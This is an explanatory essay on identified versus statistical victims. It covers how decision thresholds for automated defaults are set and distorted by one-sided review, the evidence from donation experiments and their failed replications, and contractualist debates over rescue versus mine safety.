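# Identified and statistical victims in the choice of defaults for automated decisions

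## Identified people, statistical people and automatic defaults

In 1968 the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished an individual life from a statistical life. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, he wrote, strangers will swamp the post office with nickels and dimes to save her. But if it is reported that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate, causing a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) open *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, an early attempt to test why people respond this way, with the passage.

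The girl in the passage has no name, but she stands out because she is one particular person and everybody knows she is in danger. An identified victim is a particular person known to be at high risk of harm, whether or not anyone knows their name. A statistical victim is one of the people a risk will probably harm, when nobody can yet say who they will be. The identified-victim effect is the reported tendency to do more for identified victims than for statistical ones when the harm is the same. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) connects the effect with a habit of paying for treatment ahead of prevention. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) reports that donation experiments have partly confirmed the effect. It also describes a second, less well documented form, in which people more readily accept an action that will harm somebody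 unidentified than one that will harm an identified person.

Both forms bear on automated decisions. Software now scores defendants, reports of child neglect, hospital scans and card payments for risk, and a rule written in advance often turns the score into an action. Whoever writes the rule must decide how far to protect the person who stands out, and how much of a burden that protection may place on everybody else. If the person who stands out comes to harm, the victim is identifiable and there may be an inquiry. The burden on everybody else may be larger in total but spread across many cases that nobody reviews.

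### Degrees of identification

If 100,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the expected number of deaths is ten. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) gives a similar example in which cleaner air lowers the risk of early death by 1 in 500,000 for each of a million residents, so the policy should save two lives. In Banzhaf's account, Schelling's contribution was to set aside what a life is worth and ask what people would pay for the small change in risk, which economists could measure.

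Statistical deaths are usually not in doubt, though the word "statistical" can suggest otherwise. If the 100,000 risks are independent, the number of deaths will fall between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, and the chance that nobody dies is roughly 1 in 22,000. A 1-in-10,000 chance of one disaster that kills all 100,000 people has the same expected toll, but by far the most likely number of deaths is then zero. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that societies usually take more care to prevent statistical deaths they can forecast than an equal expected number from a rare event.

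Several cases fall between the girl and the hospital deaths. If a rescuer hears a voice under a collapsed building, the victim counts as identified even without a name. In other cases, closer to the statistical end, the facts already determine who will die, but nobody knows who those people are. Żuradzki imagines a vaccine that fails in every child with a rare gene, about 1,000 children in a million, when nobody has tested the children for it. If a vaccine instead left every child with an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of death, the expected toll would again be about 1,000, but nothing about the children would determine beforehand which of them would die.

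A cheap genetic test would turn the carriers into identified victims without changing how many children the vaccine fails. A risk score also identifies people, but less completely. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, describe a two-stage lottery in which the first draw gives each person a level of risk and the second determines who dies. Before anybody learns the result of the first draw, all the people look alike and the lives at risk are statistical. With good information about large differences in risk, the lives become identified. A score gives imprecise information about the first draw, so "identified" is a matter of degree. Jenni and Loewenstein also describe a continuum, but theirs depends on the share of a group that will die. If 120 people are likely to die in air crashes this year, they are a tiny share of the millions who fly.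 Once a plane has crashed and killed all 120 people aboard, the victims are the whole group.

Information of this kind can reverse a decision even when the expected number of deaths does not change. Hammitt and Treich show this with a project that endangers two people, and their formula can be illustrated with figures. Suppose each person has $100,000 and would certainly survive without the project, money is worth nothing to the dead, and the project brings an average risk of death of 10%. If neither knows who bears the risk, each will accept it for $11,111, or $22,222 between them. Suppose a test then reveals that one of them carries a 20% risk and the other none. The endangered person alone now requires $25,000. A project worth $24,000 to the pair would therefore be accepted before the test and rejected after it, although the expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases.

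Hammitt and Treich find no systematic preference for identified lives in benefit-cost analysis. They find that when analysts add up what people would pay for a *reduction* in risk, knowing who will get the larger reduction lowers the total. They look to politics to explain the public's preference for identified lives.

### Defaults, flags and the two errors

Card payments are a simple, low-stakes example of an automated decision. A bank cannot have a clerk review every purchase, so it gives its system a default, which is what the system does unless someone steps in. The default might be to approve a payment when the estimated chance of fraud is low and refuse it otherwise. The system may flag a purchase, marking it for different handling such as refusal or a closer look. An override is a human decision that replaces the default in one case, as when a clerk phones the customer and lets a flagged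 payment through.

An automated decision can be wrong in two ways. A missed case, or false negative, is a failure to act when action was needed, such as when a bank pays a thief. A false alarm, or false positive, is an action that wasn't needed, such as when the bank refuses an honest customer at the till. Reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, unless the estimates improve. For example, a bank could eliminate missed fraud by refusing every payment, but it would then refuse every honest customer too.

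Approving every payment is a decision, even if it looks like doing nothing, because the bank knows that some of the payments are fraudulent and lets them through. Medical statisticians treat inaction the same way when they judge a prediction model. In decision curve analysis, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains, they compare the model with two default strategies, treating every patient and treating none. Treating none harms the patients whom treatment would have helped, and the analyst compares that harm with the harms of the other strategies.

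People can override an automated default only in the cases they review, so the default determines the outcome of all the others. A clerk who checks flagged payments may approve many from honest customers that would otherwise have been refused, but will never see the fraud that went through without a flag.

### Where the threshold belongs

The decision threshold is the estimated risk above which a system acts. There is a standard way to find it. Let *p* be the probability that a case needs action, *M* the cost of a missed case and *F* the cost of a false alarm, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Leaving the case alone costs *pM* on average, since with probability *p* it turns out to be a missed case. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average. Acting is the cheaper course when

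*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so that *F* = 1 and *M* = 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. In 100 cases at that risk, not acting on any of them would let ten go wrong, for a total harm of 10 × 9 = 90. Acting on all of them would burden ninety people needlessly, for a total harm of 90 × 1, which is also 90.

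Doctors have known the rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a model by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Their answer was 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With *M* for *B* and *F* for *H*, the two formulas are the same. The medical version makes it plainer that *M* should include only the harm that acting would prevent, because *B* is the difference that treatment makes to a sick patient. If the action works half the time, *M* drops from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%. A rule-writer who counts the full harm of the outcome, and forgets how often the action fails to prevent it, will set the threshold too low.

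Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for machine learning and used card payments as an example. In his example, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest one costs $20 in annoyance, approving an honest one earns 2% of the price, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole price. For a $1,000 purchase, a false alarm therefore costs $40, made up of $20 in annoyance and $20 in lost commission, which is an opportunity cost. A missed fraud costs $1,020. The bank should refuse the payment once the chance of fraud passes 3.8%, even though at that level about 96 of every 100 customers it turns away are honest. For a $100 purchase, the threshold is about 15%.

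The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the relative weight of the two errors. Anyone who uses a threshold of 10% is treating one missed case as equal to nine false alarms, even if nobody ever stated that ratio. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms aim to maximize the number of correct predictions, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. An agency that installs such a classifier and keeps that threshold is treating the two errors as equally bad, probably without having discussed it. People also make mistakes when calculating the threshold. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, assigns a cost of 5 to a missed bad loan and 1 to a false alarm, and gives the threshold as 1/5. That is the ratio of the costs; Elkan's formula, which the documentation cites, gives 1/6.

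People can use the formula to check whether their threshold agrees with the values they profess, but it doesn't determine what *M* and *F* should be. People disagree about how bad the two errors are, and somebody who believes that an identified person has a special claim on help could argue for a larger *M*. Doctors also don't reliably follow the model. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have often looked implausibly far from the ones doctors use. They suggest this is partly because earlier versions left out how differently people may weigh the harms of treatment against the harms of disease.

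### What one-sided review does to the threshold

An institution learns about its errors through complaints, lawsuits, inspections and news stories, which don't expose both kinds of error equally. Often the missed case is the one that surfaces, because someone is harmed and an investigator finds a score and a decision to do nothing in the file. The victim was statistical when the system made that decision but is now an identified person.

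A false alarm may leave no such trail. If the system acts and no harm follows, there may be no way to tell whether the action prevented harm or was unnecessary. The record holds the true outcome only for cases that the system decided one way, a problem known as selective labels. Żuradzki describes an extreme version in mass vaccination, where there may be no fact of the matter afterwards about who would have died without it. People whom an intervention burdened without benefit are just as hard to distinguish from those it saved, and may not know themselves that they didn't benefit.

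Hammitt and Treich note that the public can easily hold a decision-maker responsible when the victim becomes known after the event, while deaths that stay anonymous may go unnoticed or be hard to connect with any decision. Jenni and Loewenstein relate this to the difference between judging ex ante, by people's prospects before the event, and ex post, once it is known what has happened to whom. Responsibility is almost absent from the ex ante view and becomes plain only ex post. A threshold is chosen before anyone knows whom it will affect, but critics will mostly judge it once they do know.

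Put numbers on this one-sided review. Keep *F* = 1 and *M* = 9, and let reviewers see 90% of missed cases but only 10% of false alarms. On average a missed case now costs the institution 8.1 that it can see, and a false alarm costs it 0.1. If the institution minimises the costs it sees, its threshold becomes

0.1 / (0.1 + 8.1), or about 1.2%.

The threshold has moved from 10% to 1.2%, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad a missed case or a false alarm is. An official who defended 1.2% openly would have to say that one missed case outweighs 81 false alarms, but under one-sided review no official ever has to say this.

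The damage falls on the cases between the two thresholds. Take 10,000 of them with an average risk of 4%, so that 400 need action and 9,600 do not. At the proper threshold the system would leave every one alone. At the lower threshold it acts on them all, and, assuming that the action always works, the accounts look like this:

| | Full cost | Cost that reviewers see |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (400 cases at 9 each) | 3,600 | 3,240 |
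| Harm caused (9,600 cases at 1 each) | 9,600 | 960 |
| Balance | 6,000 worse | 2,280 better |

The 3,240 is the drop in missed cases that reviewers would otherwise have found. The policy does more than twice as much harm as good, even though they have good evidence that it works and every figure they see is accurate.

These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real system. But real data also show that acting on everyone does net good only where the average risk exceeds the threshold. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* compared a risk model with treating all the patients. About 15% of them had a cardiovascular event, and treating everyone did net good only at thresholds below roughly 15%. Above that, the harm from needless treatment grew.

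The threshold is distorted only when reviewers see different shares of the missed cases and the false alarms. If they saw 5% of each, they would have a poor idea of the total damage, but the threshold would stay at 10% because both visible totals would shrink by the same factor. Reviewers who knew the two percentages could correct the distortion by dividing each visible total by the share they see, so 960 divided by 0.1 gives back the 9,600. In practice, an institution is unlikely to know what share of its false alarms surfaces.

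Banzhaf's history describes an early case of analysts leaving a harm out of an optimisation. In 1949 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation it funded, to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and recommended filling the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. It gave the aircrews' lives a weight of zero because its analysts saw no way to quantify them. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND hurried out a narrower study. The crews were statistical victims, but they had colleagues among the decision-makers who could imagine being in their place, which people harmed by false alarms seldom have.

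When false alarms are more visible than missed cases, the bias instead favors inaction. If reviewers see 90% of false alarms and 10% of missed cases, each kind of error has an average visible cost of 0.9, and the threshold for acting rises to 50%. If 1,000 cases have an average risk of 30% and all fall below the new threshold, leaving them alone costs 2,700 in missed cases, while acting would have cost 700 in false alarms. Reviewers see only 270 of the first cost and would have seen 630 of the second, so they approve of the inaction.

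Public agencies that rely on complaints can miss mistakes that benefit the people they deal with. An innocent person under arrest will protest, but a guilty suspect has no reason to report that the police wrongly let him go (Chicago Booth, *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, 2005). An immigrant whom officials admitted by mistake will not report the error either. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) argues that where complaints are a main form of oversight, officials have a reason to give people what they ask for, whether or not they deserve it, to avoid a complaint. Even the agency's best response in his model involves ignoring some legitimate complaints and taking too long over decisions.

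## Do people really help identified victims more? The donation experiments

Complaints, lawsuits and press coverage can lead an agency to change a threshold even if nobody there feels anything for the people concerned. But the usual explanation for favoring an identified victim is that people sympathize more with a particular person and so give more to help. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give people a few dollars, or ask them to imagine having some, and invite them to donate part of it. The early experiments found large effects, but later experiments with more participants have mostly found tiny effects or none.

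### Fixing who the victim is

Any detail about a victim, even a first name, may itself evoke sympathy. An experimenter who names one victim and not another therefore can't tell whether donors responded to the name or to the fact that the victim was a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by selecting a specific victim but telling donors nothing about them.

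In one laboratory game, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens and a number. They then drew cards to determine which half would keep the money and which half would return it. Each student who kept the money could give some of it to one who had lost it. Some givers drew the recipient's number before choosing an amount, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned who held which number. The 39 givers who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and the 37 who drew afterwards gave $2.12. Nearly the same proportion gave something (85% and 81%), so drawing first mainly increased the size of gifts rather than the number of givers.

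If the timing of the draw made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. The evidence is probably a little weaker than that, because the experimenters assigned whole sessions to one version or the other but analysed the results as if they had assigned each student separately.

A follow-up experiment used a real charity. At the airport and in shopping centers around Pittsburgh, 234 people filled in a survey for $5 and received a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for families in need. The letter described four families on the waiting list. In about half the letters, Habitat had already chosen which family would get the house, but the letter didn't reveal which one. In the others, Habitat had yet to choose. People gave $2.93 on average when the family had been chosen and $2.33 when it hadn't, and 70% gave something in the first group, compared with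 57% in the second.

This is the cleanest test of identification, since the two letters contained the same facts about the same families. But the gap was only 60 cents and just reached the usual standard of significance. The experiment also didn't show that sympathy caused the gap. When Small and Loewenstein showed each of 42 other students one of the letters, the two groups felt about equally sympathetic. The researchers didn't find this surprising, because the students weren't being asked for real money.

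### Rokia and the eight sick children

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 for a survey and then gave them an appeal from Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her picture. Others read that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi, with similar figures for Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia.

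In the first study, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Without the lesson, people gave $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson nearly closed the gap, mainly by reducing the gifts to Rokia.

Perhaps people had taken "more strongly" to mean "too strongly" and were trying to please the researchers. To test this, a second study, with 99 people, compared that wording with a lesson about reacting *less* strongly to statistics. The wording made no difference. In a third study, with 159 people, the average gift was $2.38 from people shown Rokia alone and $1.14 from those shown the statistics alone, but only $1.43 from those shown both. In a fourth, with 165 people, those who had done arithmetic problems gave Rokia less than those who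 had answered questions about their feelings, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed. If these results hold, an agency that warns its staff about the bias should expect them to help the person in front of them less without helping anyone else more.

Small and colleagues attribute the effect to sympathy, but their direct evidence is weak. People in the first study rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and the ratings for Rokia and for the statistics did not differ significantly. The ratings did correlate more strongly with donations among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39).

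Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether identification also helps a group. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight. In both cases, the children would die unless somebody raised a total of 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. Some students learned nothing more, and others learned the children's ages, their ages and names, or their ages, names and faces. The students then said how much they would give, but did not pay.

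The average pledge for a single child rose from 47 shekels with no details to 84 with all of them. For the eight children, it was 44 without details and 43 with them. These figures are noisy because each version had only about 30 students. Giving only the single child's age apparently lowered the average to 26, though that drop could easily be chance. In a second experiment, with 112 students, the single identified child also caused the most distress. A third experiment, with real money, showed the same pattern.

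### What else changes when a victim gets a name

Rokia differs from three million children in Malawi in more ways than having a name. She is a single victim, and donors can picture her. Her hunger is already happening, while a statistical death is a forecast. A gift can help all of the victims donors are considering when she is the only one, but the same gift can help only a tiny fraction of three million. People can also be blamed for failing to help once everybody knows who is in danger.

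Jenni and Loewenstein tried to separate four of these causes before the donation experiments began. They gave 86 people pairs of scenarios that differed, as far as possible, in only one respect, and asked them to rate how important it was to act in each. The table shows how many people rated each scenario higher.

| Possible cause | Scenario A | Scenario B | A higher | B higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
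| Vividness | A young secretary on her way to her parents is hurt in a crash | "A person" is hurt in a crash | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Contaminated yogurt will kill exactly ten people | An allergy to yogurt will kill about ten | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group saved | A program saves all 25 people who die each year at one interchange | A program saves 25 of 50,000 road deaths | 44 | 13 | 29 |
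| Blame after the event | A pesticide has already poisoned someone | A pesticide is about to poison someone | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Only the share of the group that would be saved swayed a majority. Vividness had no effect, and people who cared about the timing leaned towards prevention. The priority given to deaths that were certain may have been related to blame, since a company is more obviously at fault for contamination than for an allergy. This priority also disappeared among 41 other people who saw the scenarios side by side. The preference for saving 25 out of 25 persisted in that group (21 chose it and 3 chose the opposite), which suggests that it was deliberate. However, as Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledge, a program that ends all the deaths at one interchange may just seem more believable than one that saves 25 lives somewhere in the country. In their follow-up survey of 121 airport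 visitors, the share of the group again had an effect, but it was only marginally significant.

If the housing appeal's result holds, share can't fully explain why people give more to identified victims, because both letters described the same four families. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, propose that identification and the number of victims affect giving through different mental processes, so an experiment that compares Rokia with millions of victims mixes the two. In Kogut and Ritov's *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), people who saw only one appeal gave more to a single identified child than to a group, but those who saw both appeals together gave similar amounts to each, and less overall.

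Researchers still call all of these effects the identifiable victim effect. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) describes it as a range of phenomena that includes responses to names, photographs and small reference groups.

### Bigger samples, smaller effects

A meta-analysis published in 2016 pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Gifts in the first Rokia study had a standard deviation of roughly $2, so an effect of that size would have been about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 that Small and colleagues found. The three studies with the most statistical power had effects close to zero, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. The effect looked most reliable when an appeal for money showed a single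 poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need, much as the Rokia appeal did.

Even 0.05 may be too high, because journals more readily publish experiments that find an effect, which tends to inflate the average of published results. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies with methods that allow for this. Their estimate was 0.002, worth less than a cent on the Rokia scale, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. In their own version of the Rokia experiment, identification explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.3%, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications. An average near zero doesn't rule out an effect in some kinds of appeal, but this replication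 failed in the setting where the effect had looked strongest.

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online and kept 1,835 of them. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give to one sick child or to eight. The average pledge was about $3 in every version. Names and photographs made no detectable difference to pledges, distress or sympathy, whether for one child or for eight. But people pledged less to children with Russian names and nationality than to American children, so identifying a victim can also reduce the help that victim gets.

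*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports a larger set of experiments, five studies with 7,996 people, that measured feelings separately from pledges. In most of them, participants imagined an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 kindergarten children from poor families. In the first study, people who saw a photograph of one of the children pledged $64 on average and those who saw no photograph pledged $73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then added a story about the girl, four-year-old Laura, whose parents could barely pay for rent and food. Identification made people feel more, but they did not pledge more. In an appeal for childhood cancer treatment, a personal letter from parents to the child they had lost lowered pledges.

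Sympathy rose here but giving did not, which fits poorly with the theory that sympathy drives the effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018), which looked at volunteering and support for policies as well as donations, likewise found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

### Three replies to the failed replications

Defenders of the effect can object that hypothetical donations are a poor test. People who pay nothing may not feel much, as Small and Loewenstein suggested of their own 42 students, and Majumder's and Moche's teams both used hypothetical money. The objection has some merit, but Kogut and Ritov also got their first two results with hypothetical money. Their real-money experiment has no replication listed in FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, which includes only the attempt by Majumder and colleagues.

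In *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) used real donations to test whether people help identified children because they care or because they would otherwise feel guilty. The study was a registered report, so the researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They recruited 3,671 people online. Each participant could take 60 pence and leave 10 pence for a child in need, or take 50 pence and give the child 50. In one experiment, the researchers had either already drawn the child from a group or would do so later, much as in the housing appeal. In the other, some participants saw the child's name, age, nationality and photograph.

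Identification made no difference in either experiment. In the first, 93% chose the generous option when the child had already been selected and 92% when the child hadn't. In the second, 91% chose it for a named child and 93% for an unnamed one. Vu and colleagues point out that figures this high leave little room for an increase. A choice between two options also can't show whether people would have given more, and in Small and Loewenstein's game identification increased the size of gifts but barely changed the number of givers.

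The ceiling explains only part of the result. Other participants didn't know which option was better for the child, though they could find out for free with one click. More than half chose not to look, and generous choices fell to around 60%, which left plenty of room for identification to help. Yet participants chose generously 64% of the time when the child was named and 66% when the child was not. They were slightly more generous to a child the researchers had already selected than to one not yet selected, but the difference fell just short of significance in a test that allowed for who had looked (*p* = 0.061). The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations. The effect was 0.60 in the laboratory game and about 0.26 in the housing appeal, so Vu and colleagues had a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the game's but could have missed one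 the size of the housing appeal's.

Critics can also object that people who answer online surveys for money may have seen many such appeals, and that they differ from Israeli undergraduates or travellers at an airport. Majumder and colleagues answer that online workers often give similar results to representative samples of Americans, and that an effect confined to particular groups would matter less in practice. Participants' values may matter more than where they were recruited. *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly* (2025) reports that the effect appeared only among people who think it right to favor their own, and reversed among people who put impartiality first. If so, an average near zero could conceal two opposite responses, but a subgroup result like this needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

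The later experiments also departed from the original designs. Kogut and Ritov let students name any sum, while Majumder and colleagues capped pledges at $5, and in one version about 36% of participants chose the maximum. The replication also used slightly distorted copies of the original photographs. The cap could hide a difference in donations but not in distress or sympathy, which participants rated on separate scales, and those ratings didn't differ either. The Moche experiments departed further. Their donations went to all 20 children, whereas Save the Children's appeal had promised the money to Rokia, so they mainly tested whether showing one child's picture increases donations to a group.

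The replies leave open a modest effect when real money goes to one particular child. They don't support the large effects in the early studies, which came from small samples and have not reappeared in large ones. A less famous result has held up better. Kogut and Ritov's students pledged no more for eight unidentified children than for one, and neither did the Americans in the replication. This indifference to numbers puts statistical victims at a disadvantage even if people don't favor identified ones.

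### From donors to agencies

A weak effect on donors doesn't show that agencies are unaffected by visible cases. The head of an agency may have to explain a decision to reporters, a court or a minister facing an election, whereas a traveller who keeps the $5 never has to explain that choice. After a widely reported child death, a child-protection agency may come under pressure that no charity experiment reproduces.

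One of Jenni and Loewenstein's scenarios comes closer to an official's position. They asked 114 people to imagine running a hospital on a tight budget. Some were told they had refused an expensive experimental treatment with a 0.1% chance of saving a child dying of lead poisoning. Others were told they had refused to pay for lead tests for every child in the area, when there was a 0.1% chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal level. A child died in both versions, but people felt significantly more responsible for the child in the hospital. This was one small survey about an imaginary job, but it measured responsibility, and officials can be held responsible whether or not they feel sympathy.

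Courts add to the pressure because they deal with one case at a time. *The Trouble with Cases*, an essay on litigation and policy, argues that a lawsuit's focus on particular people is right for deciding who is liable but a poor basis for general rules. Even if judges and juries decide every case correctly, their decisions can give a regulator a misleading picture of the cases that never reach court.

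Whether clerks act from sympathy or under pressure affects what an institution should do about its defaults. A flag on a clerk's screen usually comes with a case number and a score, and perhaps no photograph or story. Like the letter about the four families, it identifies who will be affected but gives little other information, and the evidence that this alone changes behavior is weak. If clerks protect flagged people in ways that greatly harm everyone else, they are more likely to be responding to the consequences they themselves face when a flagged case goes wrong. Teaching them about the identified-victim effect would not remove that incentive. Auditing a random sample of unflagged cases would at least reveal some of the errors there.

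## Trapped miners and mine safety: does an identified person have a stronger claim?

In August 2010 a roof collapse at the San José copper mine in northern Chile trapped 33 men for 69 days, a record according to the trade-union federation IndustriALL (*Chile's Rescue Illuminates Country's Mine Safety Shortfalls*, 2010). President Sebastián Piñera estimated that the rescue would cost $10 million to $20 million, or roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per man. Private donors paid a third, and the state copper company and the government paid the rest (Epatko, *Chile's Mine Rescue*, 2010).

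Every mine in Chile is supposed to have an emergency ladder, but the owners of this one had never finished theirs. According to The World's *Poor safety standards led Chilean mine disaster* (2016), the mining minister said the escape route stayed clear for 48 hours after the collapse, so the men could have climbed out if the ladder had reached the top. Finishing it would almost certainly have cost a small fraction of what the rescue did, but until the roof fell, the people it would have saved were statistical victims.

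In Chile, the mine's owners neglected the ladder and other people paid for the rescue, so nobody had to choose between the two. Philosophers simplify the problem by imagining one decision-maker with a single budget. Suppose the money can pay for either a rescue that saves one person from certain death or a safety measure that removes a 0.2% risk of death from each of 1,000 others. The risks are independent, and all 1,001 people are alike in age, health and anything else that might matter. The safety measure saves two lives on average. If the decision-maker pays for the rescue instead, there is a 14% chance that none of the 1,000 dies, a 27% chance that one does and a 59% chance that two or more do.

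Anyone who maximizes the expected number of lives saved will choose mine safety over rescue. The rule of rescue favors the trapped person, but it is a duty people feel and needs an argument to support it, and philosophers have offered several.

### Comparing complaints one by one

One defense of the rescue comes from contractualism. T. M. Scanlon, its best-known proponent, holds that an action is right if the agent could justify it to each person affected. People can object only on their own behalf, and their complaints cannot be added together. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between curing Ann's fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Nobody with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as Ann's, so a contractualist saves Ann however many headaches there are.

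Johann Frick's ex ante contractualism extends the theory to risk by discounting each complaint by the probability of the harm. The trapped person has a complaint of 1 against being left to die, and each of the 1,000 others has a complaint of 0.002 against losing the safety measure. The largest complaint takes priority, so the rescue goes ahead.

In Frick's own example, which has the same expected toll, a miner called Jones is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. Frick first considers a choice between saving Ann from certain death and cutting Bob's risk from 3% to 1%. Ann would clearly have the stronger claim. Adding 99 more people in Bob's position doesn't increase what Bob stands to lose, so none of the 100 has a claim as strong as Jones's.

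The argument for discounting complaints comes from an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. Every guardian who cared only about their own child would choose the second. The decision-maker could tell even the bereaved parents that the second vaccine was the best choice for their child on the information available.

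This is a strong argument for the second vaccine, but everyone's interests align in that case and conflict in the mine. For the mine, Frick needs the further premise that small complaints don't add up, no matter how many people have them. If a million people each faced the 0.2% risk, the safety measure would save 2,000 lives on average, but the largest complaint against the rescue would still be 0.002.

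Frick agrees that at some number it would be wrong to rescue Jones. He therefore adds concern for people's overall well-being as a second kind of reason, which can outweigh fairness to the trapped miner when enough lives are at stake. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, objects that Frick gives no principled way to weigh the two. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, adds that if reasons of well-being could give the right answer in all these cases, the complaints would be unnecessary. Frick would presumably pay for the rescue at a loss of two expected lives, as he does with Jones, but his theory doesn't settle whether he should at a loss of five or fifty. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, defends a similar view and concludes that it may be only part of an ethics of risk.

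### Somebody will probably die

Each of the 1,000 people will either live or die, and whoever dies will lose as much as the trapped person would have. No one's actual loss will match a complaint of 0.002, so ex post contractualists consider the complaints people will have once the outcome is known.

Michael Otsuka defends this approach with a case that Steuwer (2021) retells in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. A government must release a hazard over either Florida, where a man called Bob Johnson will lose his leg, or California, where exactly one of 40 million people will die. Each Californian's complaint is trivial when discounted by the small chance of dying, but Otsuka would still spare California. He argues that a real person will suffer the whole of this death, whereas nobody suffers the sum of a million headaches.

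In the mine example it isn't certain that anybody will die. Steuwer describes how an ex post contractualist could rank the 1,000 people by how badly they end up and discount the complaint at each place in the ranking. The worst-off person's complaint is then 0.86, because there is a 14% chance that everyone survives. The next two complaints are 0.59 and 0.32, and all 1,000 add up to 2. The trapped person's complaint is 1, so rescue wins if only the largest complaint matters, and safety wins if the complaints are added together. Francis thinks Otsuka may favor counting expected deaths, which would mean choosing safety. But Rüger, who calculates a roughly 60% chance of at least two deaths in Jones's mine, sees no reason to assume that every ex post contractualist would abandon Jones.

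Ranking the victims causes a problem when their risks are linked. If the 1,000 separate risks are replaced with a single 0.2% chance that all 1,000 people die together, the expected number of deaths is still two, but the worst-off person's complaint drops from 0.86 to 0.002. An ex post contractualist who considers only the largest complaint would now treat the danger as trivial.

The view also makes the answer depend on who decides. In another of Steuwer's cases, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted water unless the authorities add a chemical that carries a 1-in-40-million risk of death for each resident. If the state decides, there is a 63% chance that the chemical kills at least one person, whose complaint may well outweigh a lost finger. If a county of 450,000 people decides, the chance of a death there is only about 1%, and adding the chemical seems acceptable. Small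 counties could therefore each permissibly add the chemical when the state could not, although every resident would face the same risk either way. Suikkanen proposes a middle view that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people face.

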